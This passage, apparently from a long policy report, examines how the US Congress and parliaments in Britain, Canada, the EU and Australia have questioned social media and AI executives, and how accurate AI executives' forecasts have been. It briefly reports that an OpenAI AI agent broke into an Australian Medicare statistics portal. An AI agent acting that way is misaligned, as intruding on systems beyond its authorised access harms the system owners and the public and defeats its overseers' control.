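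Parents who had lost children sat behind the witnesses, holding photographs. Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to them, and Zuckerberg stood, turned round and did so. Spiegel apologised too. The prospect of the hearing may have achieved more than the questions. Earlier that month, Meta had announced new limits on what teenagers could see, and Snap had backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to protect minors from harmful design. At the hearing, Yaccarino endorsed a different bill on child sexual abuse material.

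### Testimony compared with documents

A hearing goes better when members already have the company's documents. In July 2020, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple testified to a House antitrust subcommittee that had been investigating their businesses for a year. Its staff had collected more than a million documents, so members could confront Zuckerberg with his own 2012 emails about buying Instagram to neutralise a potential competitor. Bezos conceded he could not guarantee that Amazon employees had never misused data about independent sellers.

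AP (2020) reported the next day that it was unclear how far the hearing had advanced the members' goal of reining in the companies. The Federal Trade Commission later used the emails in a monopoly case against Facebook, which it lost in November 2025.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, revealed far more than any social media executive had. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to regulators, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. One internal slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook correctly replied that the figure was self-reported and covered only girls who already had body image issues. But senators had not known the research existed. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram before Haugen testified that October.

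In February 2023 the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, the Ohio Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed five technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about removing posts. In July he scheduled a vote to hold Zuckerberg in contempt, then called it off after Meta produced more internal documents. The prospect of a contempt vote had also been enough to obtain documents in the White House Travel Office dispute of the 1990s.

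Jordan published emails in which Facebook employees discussed pressure from the White House over posts about Covid. In August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that the pressure had been wrong and that he regretted not objecting more openly. The Washington Times (2024) called the letter a "mea culpa" but said it was unclear why he sent it. He may have changed his mind, or seen an advantage in pleasing Republicans ten weeks before an election. When senators later held a hearing on the same kind of pressure, Meta and Google sent lower-ranking executives, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

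By then the courts were becoming a better source of information than Congress. In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard a young woman's claim that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), written by one of the woman's lawyers, describes the case as the first of its kind to reach a verdict. No head of a big technology company had faced a jury over child safety before Zuckerberg, according to *Zuck in the Hot Seat, Meta's $65M Election Play*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the companies. Lawyers also questioned Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, about his earlier remarks on addiction and about Meta's practice of deleting documents, the group reported in *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026).

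A trial lawyer has advantages over a senator. The judge can order the company to produce its records months before trial, and the lawyer can spend hours on a single email without yielding to a colleague with other questions. Jurors then decide whom they believe. In March, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Newsday. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms.

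The trial also let senators check Zuckerberg's 2024 testimony. He had told them that existing scientific work "has not shown a causal link" between social media and worse mental health in young people. According to Legis1, a site that summarises hearings, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contrasted that claim in May 2026 with an internal Meta file whose title referred to the "known negative effects" of Facebook and other social media on teenagers. Lanier told her that Zuckerberg's statements to Congress had "directly contradicted" Meta's secret documents.

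That accusation is stronger than the evidence for it. Zuckerberg was talking about scientific literature and causation, and a company can keep a list of known negative effects while believing that researchers haven't proved what causes them. Lanier was also arguing a client's case. But a parent who heard Zuckerberg in 2024 would hardly have guessed that Meta had such a list. If senators had had the list, they could have asked him which effects he disputed. According to *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, his subcommittee was investigating in July whether Meta and its executives had made false or misleading statements to Congress.

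TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified to a House committee in March 2023 at a hearing that lasted about five hours. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, told him about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who killed himself in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nasca's parents were in the room, and Chew expressed sympathy. CBS News' *TikTok CEO faces intense questioning from House committee* (2023) reported that Chew struggled to convince members that the app protected users' data.

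Only a confidential company document explained what had happened to Nasca's account. TikTok had changed its algorithm to stop showing people the same harmful subjects repeatedly, but it withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of users, which included him. In the last two weeks of his life he viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal struggle. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that TikTok's own review found the protection "did not take effect on this user by design". Bloomberg published the story in August 2026, more than three years after Chew's testimony. Bilirakis could not have asked about the control group at the hearing because he did not know it existed.

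The lawsuits revealed more than any of the other sources because they produced many documents and forced executives to explain them. But Haugen's disclosures came much sooner and helped to start the litigation. State attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram weeks after she testified, and dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey did not get the company to trial until August 2026 (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026). They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to hook children and lied about the risks (Ruwitch, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). Meta later settled (ABC News, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*, 2026).

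The states therefore needed almost five years to get from a leak to a trial. That is longer than Sam Altman expected it to take to reach AGI, which he told the Senate in 2025 would be less than four years.

### How companies protect themselves from their own records

An executive can also avoid learning things. At the August trial, lawyers asked Mosseri about evidence that Instagram employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety. He said this was "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If that is true, he could have testified to Congress honestly and still left out the most important facts. This is a good reason to also question the people who prepare a chief executive's briefings.

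Companies may also stop doing research that could embarrass them. Six current and former Meta employees gave information to a Senate subcommittee for a hearing on 9 September 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2026). Two testified and four stayed anonymous, but two of those four, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, have since come forward. They allege that Meta fired them after they cooperated, and that managers had told them to avoid research that could make Meta liable under children's privacy law. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, put these allegations to Meta in a letter of 22 July 2026 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026).

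In the same letter he quoted Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who had reportedly told staff that people expect leaks to pressure the company to change, but "the opposite is more likely."

Grassley's letter also shows that Meta is slow to answer a committee chairman who doesn't use a subpoena. When he wrote it, he was still waiting for a full reply to his questions from April 2025. Four months before the letter, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) had made the same complaint about other requests. Grassley got better results when he asked eight companies, including Meta, TikTok, Discord and xAI, why they weren't properly reporting child exploitation to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. All eight replied, and he published their responses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. Those questions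 were narrow, and the clearinghouse could check the answers against the reports it received.

### Which bills became law

Congress has passed a few laws on online platforms since 2018, but not the broader child-safety and competition bills that members have promoted at hearings for years.

| Bill | What it would do or does | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| REPORT Act | Makes platforms report more kinds of child exploitation and keep the evidence longer | Law since May 2024 |
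| TikTok divestment law | Bans TikTok unless its Chinese owner sells it | Law since April 2024 |
| Take It Down Act | Criminalises sharing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a request | Law since May 2025 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Makes platforms take reasonable care to protect minors from harmful design | Passed the Senate 91–3 in July 2024 but not the House; a Senate committee approved a new version in August 2026 |
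| COPPA 2.0 | Extends children's privacy protections to teenagers under 17 | Passed the Senate in 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate in July 2024 and January 2026 |
| STOP CSAM Act | Strengthens the law against online child sexual abuse material | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee; awaiting a Senate vote in May 2026 |
| Online competition bill | Stops the largest platforms from favouring their own products | Approved in committee 16–6 in January 2022; reintroduced in June 2026 |

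Chief executives' testimony had little to do with the laws that passed. The Take It Down Act grew out of complaints from victims, including a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, and Melania Trump supported it. The Senate passed the REPORT Act before the January 2024 hearing. Chew's testimony may have helped persuade Congress to force a sale of TikTok, but the House didn't act until a year later, and the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 50–0 for the bill straight after a classified briefing.

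The Kids Online Safety Act is a better candidate for a law that hearings nearly produced. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal introduced it four months after Haugen testified, and the Senate passed it six months after the hearing with the five chief executives. It then stalled in the House, where Republican leaders worried that it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. The competition bill had also stalled in 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that it had support in both parties, but that the Democratic leaders of the House and Senate showed little urgency about holding a vote. Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced it in June 2026, and the industry opposed it again, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

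The House and Senate still disagreed about children's online safety in the summer of 2026. In June the House passed a package that does not require companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a stronger package that also covers AI chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Any of these bills that both chambers have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins.

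### The hearing planned for 23 June 2026

The March verdicts revived interest in hearing from the executives. On 13 May Blackburn held a subcommittee hearing on the two cases, where the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin said it was time to call the chief executives back and ask what they had done in the previous two years. Grassley had already invited Zuckerberg, Pichai, Chew and Spiegel to testify before the full Judiciary Committee on 23 June, according to Roll Call's *Social media CEOs called to Senate Judiciary hearing*. The hearing's title included the question of whether this was "Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment". A 2024 Senate resolution had proposed the same date as a day of remembrance for victims of social media, and the two mothers who lead that campaign both lost sons on 23 June.

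By mid-May, none of the four executives had committed to testify. Grassley's spokesperson said staff were in "active conversations" and hoped to have confirmation soon. Grassley did not announce any subpoenas, although the committee had shown two years earlier it was willing to use them.

Politico reported that the White House had helped Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai avoid a Senate hearing planned for 23 June, according to the Washington Examiner's 25 June article *Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai reportedly spared from tough Senate hearing*. Politico's five sources said Grassley had agreed to accept lower-level executives in return for the Trump administration's support for his bills against online child exploitation and sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of a victim. The substitute hearing had not yet taken place when the Examiner published its article,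 and it is unclear whether it ever did. Families and campaigners commemorated 270 victims of online harm in Washington that month, according to Ortiz (2026) in *La presión para regular el uso de redes sociales en menores*.

If the report is accurate, Grassley's bargain is easier to defend than it sounds. Six years of hearings with chief executives had not led to a law on platform design, while support from a president of his own party could get his bills through both chambers. He had sponsored the bills long before the reported deal, and his committee had approved them in February. They deal with terrible crimes, and the package is named after James Woods, a teenager who killed himself in 2022 after criminals extorted him online.

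But the bills require very little of the companies. *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (2026), written for the May hearing, names three of them, including the Stop Sextortion Act. As Roll Call describes them, they concern sentences for abuse material, threats to distribute it, and schemes to coerce children into violence. They punish the people who commit these crimes and do not make Meta or Google redesign anything. In exchange for laws against these offenders, Zuckerberg and Pichai would have avoided a day of hostile questions about their products.

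An AI company could seek a similar deal, in which its chief executive might avoid testifying about superintelligence if the White House supported a chair's bill on a subject such as AI fraud. A Democratic chair in 2027 would have less to gain from President Trump's support, although he could still offer not to veto a bill.

In the following months, committees continued to hear from less senior company officials. Rozen (2026) reported in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that TikTok's American security chief would testify to a House committee in September about Chinese involvement in the company.

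### Do legislators learn anything at hearings?

Political scientists have tried to measure how much of a hearing is for show. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park studied the transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. Park defined grandstanding as using a hearing to send the public a political message rather than to gather information. People judged a sample of members' statements, and a computer model trained on their judgments scored the rest.

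Park found that members grandstand more when they have less power to legislate. Grandstanding is more common among minority-party members when one party controls both Congress and the White House, among members of powerful committees who don't chair them, and on committees that deal with subjects the president dominates, such as foreign affairs and homeland security. In *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Park found that members who grandstand more go on to win a larger share of the vote. Members therefore have an electoral incentive to use their five minutes for a speech.

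These results are partly encouraging for hearings in 2027. Democrats will chair the committees, so on Park's theory they will have less reason to grandstand than they did in the minority. But their power to legislate will still be limited, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto them. AI hearings could also easily end up in the homeland security committees, where Park found more grandstanding. And a session with Altman or Zuckerberg attracts many more cameras than most of the 12,820 ordinary House hearings in the studies did, which probably increases the temptation to grandstand.

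*How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, used records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It found that different kinds of witnesses provide different amounts of analytical information, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. A committee that mainly wants to understand AI would not necessarily start with a chief executive. But these studies measure only what people say at hearings. They would miss the main benefit of Zuckerberg's 2024 testimony, which gave lawyers and senators a public statement to compare with Meta's files two years later.

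### Past harms and future ones

In the social media hearings, lawmakers asked about things that had already happened. Cambridge Analytica had the data, Nasca had watched the videos, and parents in the room could contradict a witness who played down the danger. When testimony was vague, someone could eventually find a document that settled the question.

An AI company's records can show that an executive's testimony contradicts the company's own forecasts, but not which forecast is right. Suppose a chief executive testifies that superintelligence is at least ten years away, but an internal plan for buying chips assumes it will arrive in three. A committee could fairly accuse the executive of misleading it, as Blackburn accused Zuckerberg. But while Haugen's slides reported what girls had told Facebook, even a confidential forecast from Anthropic's files would be someone's opinion about the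 future.

Timelines will be tested when their dates arrive, but a disaster forecast may never be. Suppose an executive gives a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity goes extinct, no jury will be alive to hear a case about the forecast, and if it survives, the estimate could still have been reasonable.

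## How have parliaments outside the United States fared?

The people that committees outside the United States most want to question usually live in California, where Congress can summon them but a British or Canadian summons has no legal force. The European Parliament can't compel private citizens to testify at all. Yet a legislature's legal powers are a poor guide to who will turn up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg answered questions at the European Parliament but refused to appear before the British one.

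These are the main attempts to question the heads of Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Date | Who asked | Whom they wanted | Power to compel | Who appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–November 2018 | UK Commons culture committee | Zuckerberg | Only if he entered the UK | Facebook's technology chief, then a policy vice president |
| May 2018 | European Parliament | Zuckerberg | None | Zuckerberg |
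| May 2019 | Canadian Commons ethics committee | Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg | Only if they entered Canada | Two policy officials |
| February–March 2026 | Canadian ministers | OpenAI's safety staff, then Sam Altman | None | OpenAI representatives, then Altman by video |
| September 2026 | Australian Senate inquiry | Altman and Dario Amodei | Only if they entered Australia | Neither |

### Zuckerberg and the House of Commons

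Select committees of the House of Commons investigate a subject or a government department and can "send for persons, papers and records". Most witnesses accept an invitation. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a summons, and if that fails it can ask the whole House to declare the person in contempt.

The House of Commons can do very little when a witness refuses to give evidence. It last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880, and many lawyers doubt that it could do either today. In April 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence about false news, but this did not prevent him from becoming the prime minister's chief adviser less than four months later.

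A summons can still work on someone with a lot to lose in Britain. In July 2011 Rupert Murdoch told the culture committee that he couldn't attend its hearing on phone hacking at one of his newspapers. The committee summoned him and his son James, and both testified five days later. Murdoch was an American citizen, but he was in London, owned British newspapers, and had just been forced by public anger to abandon a bid for the broadcaster BSkyB.

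Britain's Parliament could not compel Mark Zuckerberg to testify while he stayed in California. In March 2018 Damian Collins, the Conservative who chaired the culture committee, asked him to testify about Cambridge Analytica. Facebook instead sent Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, and the committee complained that he had left about 40 questions unanswered. Collins threatened to summon Zuckerberg the next time he came to Britain, but Facebook replied that he had no plans to come.

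The committee had more success with Ted Kramer, who ran an American software company called Six4Three, after learning that November that he was in London on business. His company was suing Facebook and had obtained many of its internal emails, which a Californian judge had sealed. The Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the House's orders, sent an official to Kramer's hotel to demand the documents. When Kramer did not hand them over, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could face a fine or prison. Kramer, who may not have known that the House had last imprisoned an outsider 138 years earlier, then gave them the documents.

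Collins published about 250 pages in December. They included a 2013 exchange in which a Facebook employee proposed cutting off a rival video app, Vine, from data about users' friends, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." The committee obtained this exchange even though Zuckerberg never appeared before it.

The British Parliament's culture committee had also tried working with other countries. On 27 November 2018, members of nine parliaments met in Westminster to question Facebook. They left an empty chair behind Zuckerberg's nameplate, and Richard Allan, a policy vice president, answered for the company. The presence of nine countries made Zuckerberg's refusal to attend more embarrassing but gave the members no new power over him. The committee later accused him of showing contempt for Parliament, but he suffered no penalty.

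In 2021 the Commons Committee of Privileges, which deals with offences against the House, proposed that Parliament make it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse. Courts would have tried the cases, giving witnesses a fair hearing and making the threat of punishment credible. The proposal did not become law. It would have put more pressure on Cummings than on Zuckerberg, because someone who never enters Britain has little reason to fear prosecution there.

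### British inquiries into AI

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind from London, so a committee could serve a summons on him at his office. It would have no stronger sanctions than it had against Cummings, but Hassabis has a knighthood and a high reputation in Britain, and would probably find it embarrassing to refuse.

So far, the clearest request for a timeline in a British inquiry has gone to academics. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, was studying how to regulate AI. On 17 December 2025, the Conservative peer Lord Murray of Blidworth asked two professors what AI would do over the next ten years and how certain they were (committee transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

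Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, based his answer on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. He meant a system that could do any useful work expected of a remote employee. He thought superintelligence would very likely follow soon after.

Yampolskiy thought "a 90% chance of that happening within that timeframe" was reasonable, but it isn't clear what "that" referred to. He had just been talking about human-level AI, self-improving AI and record unemployment, and no one asked him which he meant.

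The other witness, Ethan Mollick, studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania. He said he could not put a precise figure on superintelligence, and gave an example of forecasters doing badly. In a 2022 tournament, the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

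Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, then asked how concerned they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. "Eleven," said Yampolskiy. Mollick said four or five. Answers on this scale are hard to interpret. Mollick's could mean that he considers a catastrophe fairly likely, or unlikely but terrible enough to worry about.

Murray's question was better because it specified a time period and asked for a level of certainty. In 2023, no senator asked Altman or Amodei for both. But Yampolskiy and Mollick don't run AI companies, and they couldn't say what the heads of those companies believe.

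The Business and Trade Committee had a chance to ask AI companies about timelines and disaster forecasts during its inquiry into AI and the workforce, which ran from April to July 2026. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) lists one large AI company, Microsoft, among the witnesses at the first session. Microsoft sent its UK vice president of corporate affairs, who appeared with a data-centre company and the trade association techUK. The session was about British competitiveness, infrastructure and investment. Even if an MP had asked for a timeline, someone who handles corporate affairs in one country could hardly have committed Microsoft to a date.

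On 16 June the committee heard from businesses that use AI, including NatWest and Siemens (UK Parliament, 2026). Another panel that day was mostly people who support or represent small firms. In July the committee heard from outside experts, such as the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey, and then from ministers.

Other committees had also heard from company officials well below the chief executive, or settled for letters. In February 2023 Google sent its director of responsible innovation, and Microsoft its UK head of corporate and legal affairs, to give evidence to the Science and Technology Committee for its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services* reports that the Treasury Committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its questions about their strategies, preparations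 for system failures and dealings with financial regulators were sensible for a committee that oversees banks, but had little to do with superintelligence.

The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from the April session mattered because a witness attacked their forecasts. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the Business and Trade Committee that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". She was sceptical of Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and recalled that OpenAI had said the same of one of its models in 2019. She thought the companies wanted people to both fear and buy their products. She believed there was still time to develop safety tests, because AI was progressing more slowly than the companies said.

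Mythos was a poor example of crying wolf, since it could find and exploit serious security flaws. But the MPs could usefully have put Hall's criticism to someone who builds these models, such as Hassabis, whom she praised in the same session because he "still stays in the UK". They could have asked him whether he thought Silicon Valley's timelines were hype.

On 8 July the Business and Trade Committee asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, how Britain's approach should change during this Parliament. Narayan apologised for giving "a diagnosis of the present" instead of a forecast. He also described Britain's dependence on American suppliers. The country couldn't make Nvidia's chips, so he had negotiated to bring in 100,000 advanced processors. Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, noted that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. This dependence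 gives the government reasons to stay on good terms with American AI companies, even if a committee would like to confront them.

### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canadian committees inherited the same powers as British ones, and they have the same weakness when a witness is abroad. They can summon witnesses, but only the full House of Commons can punish them. The natural resources committee summoned Jackson Wijaya, the owner of the pulp company Paper Excellence, after he declined an invitation to testify, according to *Another federal committee wants to hear from Suncor’s CEO* in Canada’s National Observer.

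Canada's House of Commons sometimes uses its own powers against people within its jurisdiction. In April 2024 it ordered Kristian Firth, a contractor on the government's ArriveCAN travel app, to stand at the bar of the chamber for a reprimand and questions. He was the first private citizen in more than a century required to do so.

Zuckerberg and Sandberg tested these powers in May 2019, when the Commons ethics committee summoned them to the next joint session of parliaments, which it was hosting in Ottawa. Neither came. Facebook instead sent Kevin Chan, its head of public policy in Canada, and Neil Potts, a public policy director. The committee then approved an open summons, which officials could serve if Zuckerberg or Sandberg entered Canada. This was tougher than Collins's threat, but both executives could avoid it by staying out of the country.

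In 2026 a summons with no legal force got results much faster. On 10 February an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for violating its rules on violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. On 23 February Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced that he had "summoned the senior safety team" from the United States, according to the Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI safety representatives summoned to Canada after school shooting* (2026).

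As a minister, Solomon can request a meeting but has no power to summon anyone, and a company that refuses breaks no law. OpenAI met him and three other ministers the next day.

OpenAI responded in a letter to Solomon on 26 February. In it, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, admitted that OpenAI would have reported the account to the police under its newer rules. She also admitted that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

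O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI would also work with the government on its rules for reporting threats, and adapt ChatGPT to direct people in distress to local help.

Solomon then told Altman by Zoom on 4 March that Tumbler Ridge deserved an apology, according to the Canadian Press' *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, was due to meet Altman the next day, and said afterwards that Altman had agreed to apologise publicly. OpenAI also promised to re-examine cases it had previously flagged, to report on its new detection systems, and to help British Columbia propose a national standard for when AI companies must alert the police, according to Particle.news' *Altman to Apologize to Tumbler Ridge as Canada Presses OpenAI*.

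Solomon got these concessions in less than two weeks. He had said that every option for regulating chatbots was open, and OpenAI had good reason not to seem indifferent to the murder of children. But the meetings were private, and the public learned mainly what ministers and the company chose to disclose. A committee hearing would have produced a transcript, and MPs from other parties could have asked whether the dozen employees were overruled and, if so, why.

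The concessions also did not extend to the chat records. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a California federal court in September, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026). In November the company asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and to keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

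On 26 January, two weeks before the shooting, the ethics committee heard evidence on superintelligence from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada. The hearing was part of a wider study of AI. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked what evidence justified urgent federal action. Tessari L'Allié replied that the chief executives of AI companies and many experts thought AI smarter than humans was possible "in two to five years", according to the transcript from the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026).

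Tessari L'Allié, who called himself a generalist, was relaying other people's forecasts, so he couldn't be expected to explain how each executive had arrived at a date or how confident they were. Barrett suggested that Canada might first have to address existing harms, such as chatbots that counsel suicide and sexual deepfakes of children. Tessari L'Allié wanted the government to prepare for both existing harms and the forecast ones, and called for public hearings across the country.

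### Zuckerberg in Brussels

The European Parliament can set up committees of inquiry into alleged breaches of EU law, but it can't force private witnesses to attend them. Members have sought stronger powers for years, and national governments have resisted.

Zuckerberg met the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups on 22 May 2018. They had planned to hold the session in private and agreed to broadcast it only after other members protested. Each leader asked several questions before Zuckerberg answered any, which left him less than half an hour and many questions to choose from. He grouped them by theme and spent much of his time on familiar points about safety and fake accounts.

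Guy Verhofstadt, the liberal leader, asked whether Zuckerberg wanted people to remember him as the genius who created a "digital monster". Zuckerberg didn't address the question. Philippe Lamberts, a leader of the Greens, complained that he had asked six yes-or-no questions and received no answers. Facebook sent written replies later, but by then the members could no longer ask Zuckerberg follow-up questions in person.

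An AI executive could use the same format to avoid giving a disaster forecast without refusing to give one. If ten members ask about jobs, copyright, energy and extinction, the executive can talk about jobs until time runs out.

The European Parliament's one sanction against companies that refuse to testify is to withdraw the badges that let their lobbyists enter its buildings freely. It first did this in 2017, when Monsanto refused to attend a hearing on the weedkiller glyphosate. In February 2024 it withdrew 14 badges from Amazon, which had missed hearings on working conditions in its warehouses. Lobbyists without badges can still meet members elsewhere, so the penalty is mostly an inconvenience. It matters most when the parliament is amending a law that the company cares about.

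That helps to explain why Zuckerberg chose Brussels over London. Three days after his visit, the EU's new data protection law took effect, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Members of the European Parliament had helped write that law and would write the next ones, for a much larger market than Britain's. They also offered him an easier session than Collins would have. The threat of compulsion can't have been a reason for his choice, but it's hard to tell how much each of the others mattered.

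In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which the European Parliament was then debating. He took this back within days, which also shows how much the European market matters.

A smaller country has less leverage. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying.

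### OpenAI apologises in Sydney

Australia is also a small market, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had urgent reasons to placate it. In June one of the company's AI agents had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

After the prime minister revealed the breach, a Senate inquiry led by the Greens called Altman and Amodei to testify (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). The hearing was only days away, on 1 October. Both companies said the notice was too short, and Anthropic asked for another date (Stan, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). That was a reasonable excuse for not travelling to Canberra, but it would have been weaker if the senators had offered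 a video link.

OpenAI instead sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to a different committee in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Altman declined to attend that hearing as well, although Stan says the committee never asked for him. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia, according to *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (AAP, 2026).

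Kwon flew in from the United States and began by apologizing. He conceded that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it. He also said that the company now spent a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on alignment, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The figure is vague, but a committee could ask to see the records behind it and repeat the question in a year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support a law requiring them to report such incidents.

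As in Canada, the company faced public anger and the prospect of new rules. Pearlman adds that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the public to accept data centres and research labs in Australia. The committee used that ambition as leverage. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that, a week after Kwon's testimony, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to let companies train models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations.

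Neither Pearlman nor Information Age mentions any question to Kwon about timelines or extinction. Near the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, gave him 60 seconds to make an "elevator pitch" for the benefits of AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* the next day that it was disappointing the committee "didn't lob a few harder questions". Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh testified two weeks later, the deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't supplied those questions himself. Duniam's irritation was understandable, but his committee could have asked Walsh for questions before Kwon arrived.

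## How accurate have AI executives' forecasts been?

AI executives have mostly been right about what models would soon be able to do. They have often been too early in predicting when AI would change how companies work or outdo people at everything. Their forecasts are hard to score more precisely because executives tend to say that something "could" or "may" happen and rarely define the event.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned the Senate under oath that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. The deadline he gave has passed, and researchers have since tested part of his forecast in a laboratory.

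### What Amodei predicted about biological weapons

Amodei testified that some steps in making a biological weapon need knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI of 2023 could supply some of it, though unreliably. Anthropic had studied this with biosecurity experts for six months. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Amodei extrapolated to the systems he expected in "2 to 3 years" and saw a "substantial risk" that they would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

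Amodei was more careful in his written testimony, where he said the risk applied "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", a condition he left out when he spoke. He also wrote that more people could gain the "technical capability" for an attack, which is a weaker claim than that AI would enable them to carry one out.

The forecast's deadline therefore fell between 25 July 2025 and 25 July 2026. It predicts an ability, depends on a condition, and gives a likelihood in words. Listeners dropped most of these details within hours. Senator Blumenthal, opening the hearing, said that several witnesses "put the timeline at 2 years" and that it might be shorter. Bartz's Reuters story, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported that Amodei called it a "medium-term" risk, but it omitted the years and the condition, so nobody could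 have scored the forecast from it.

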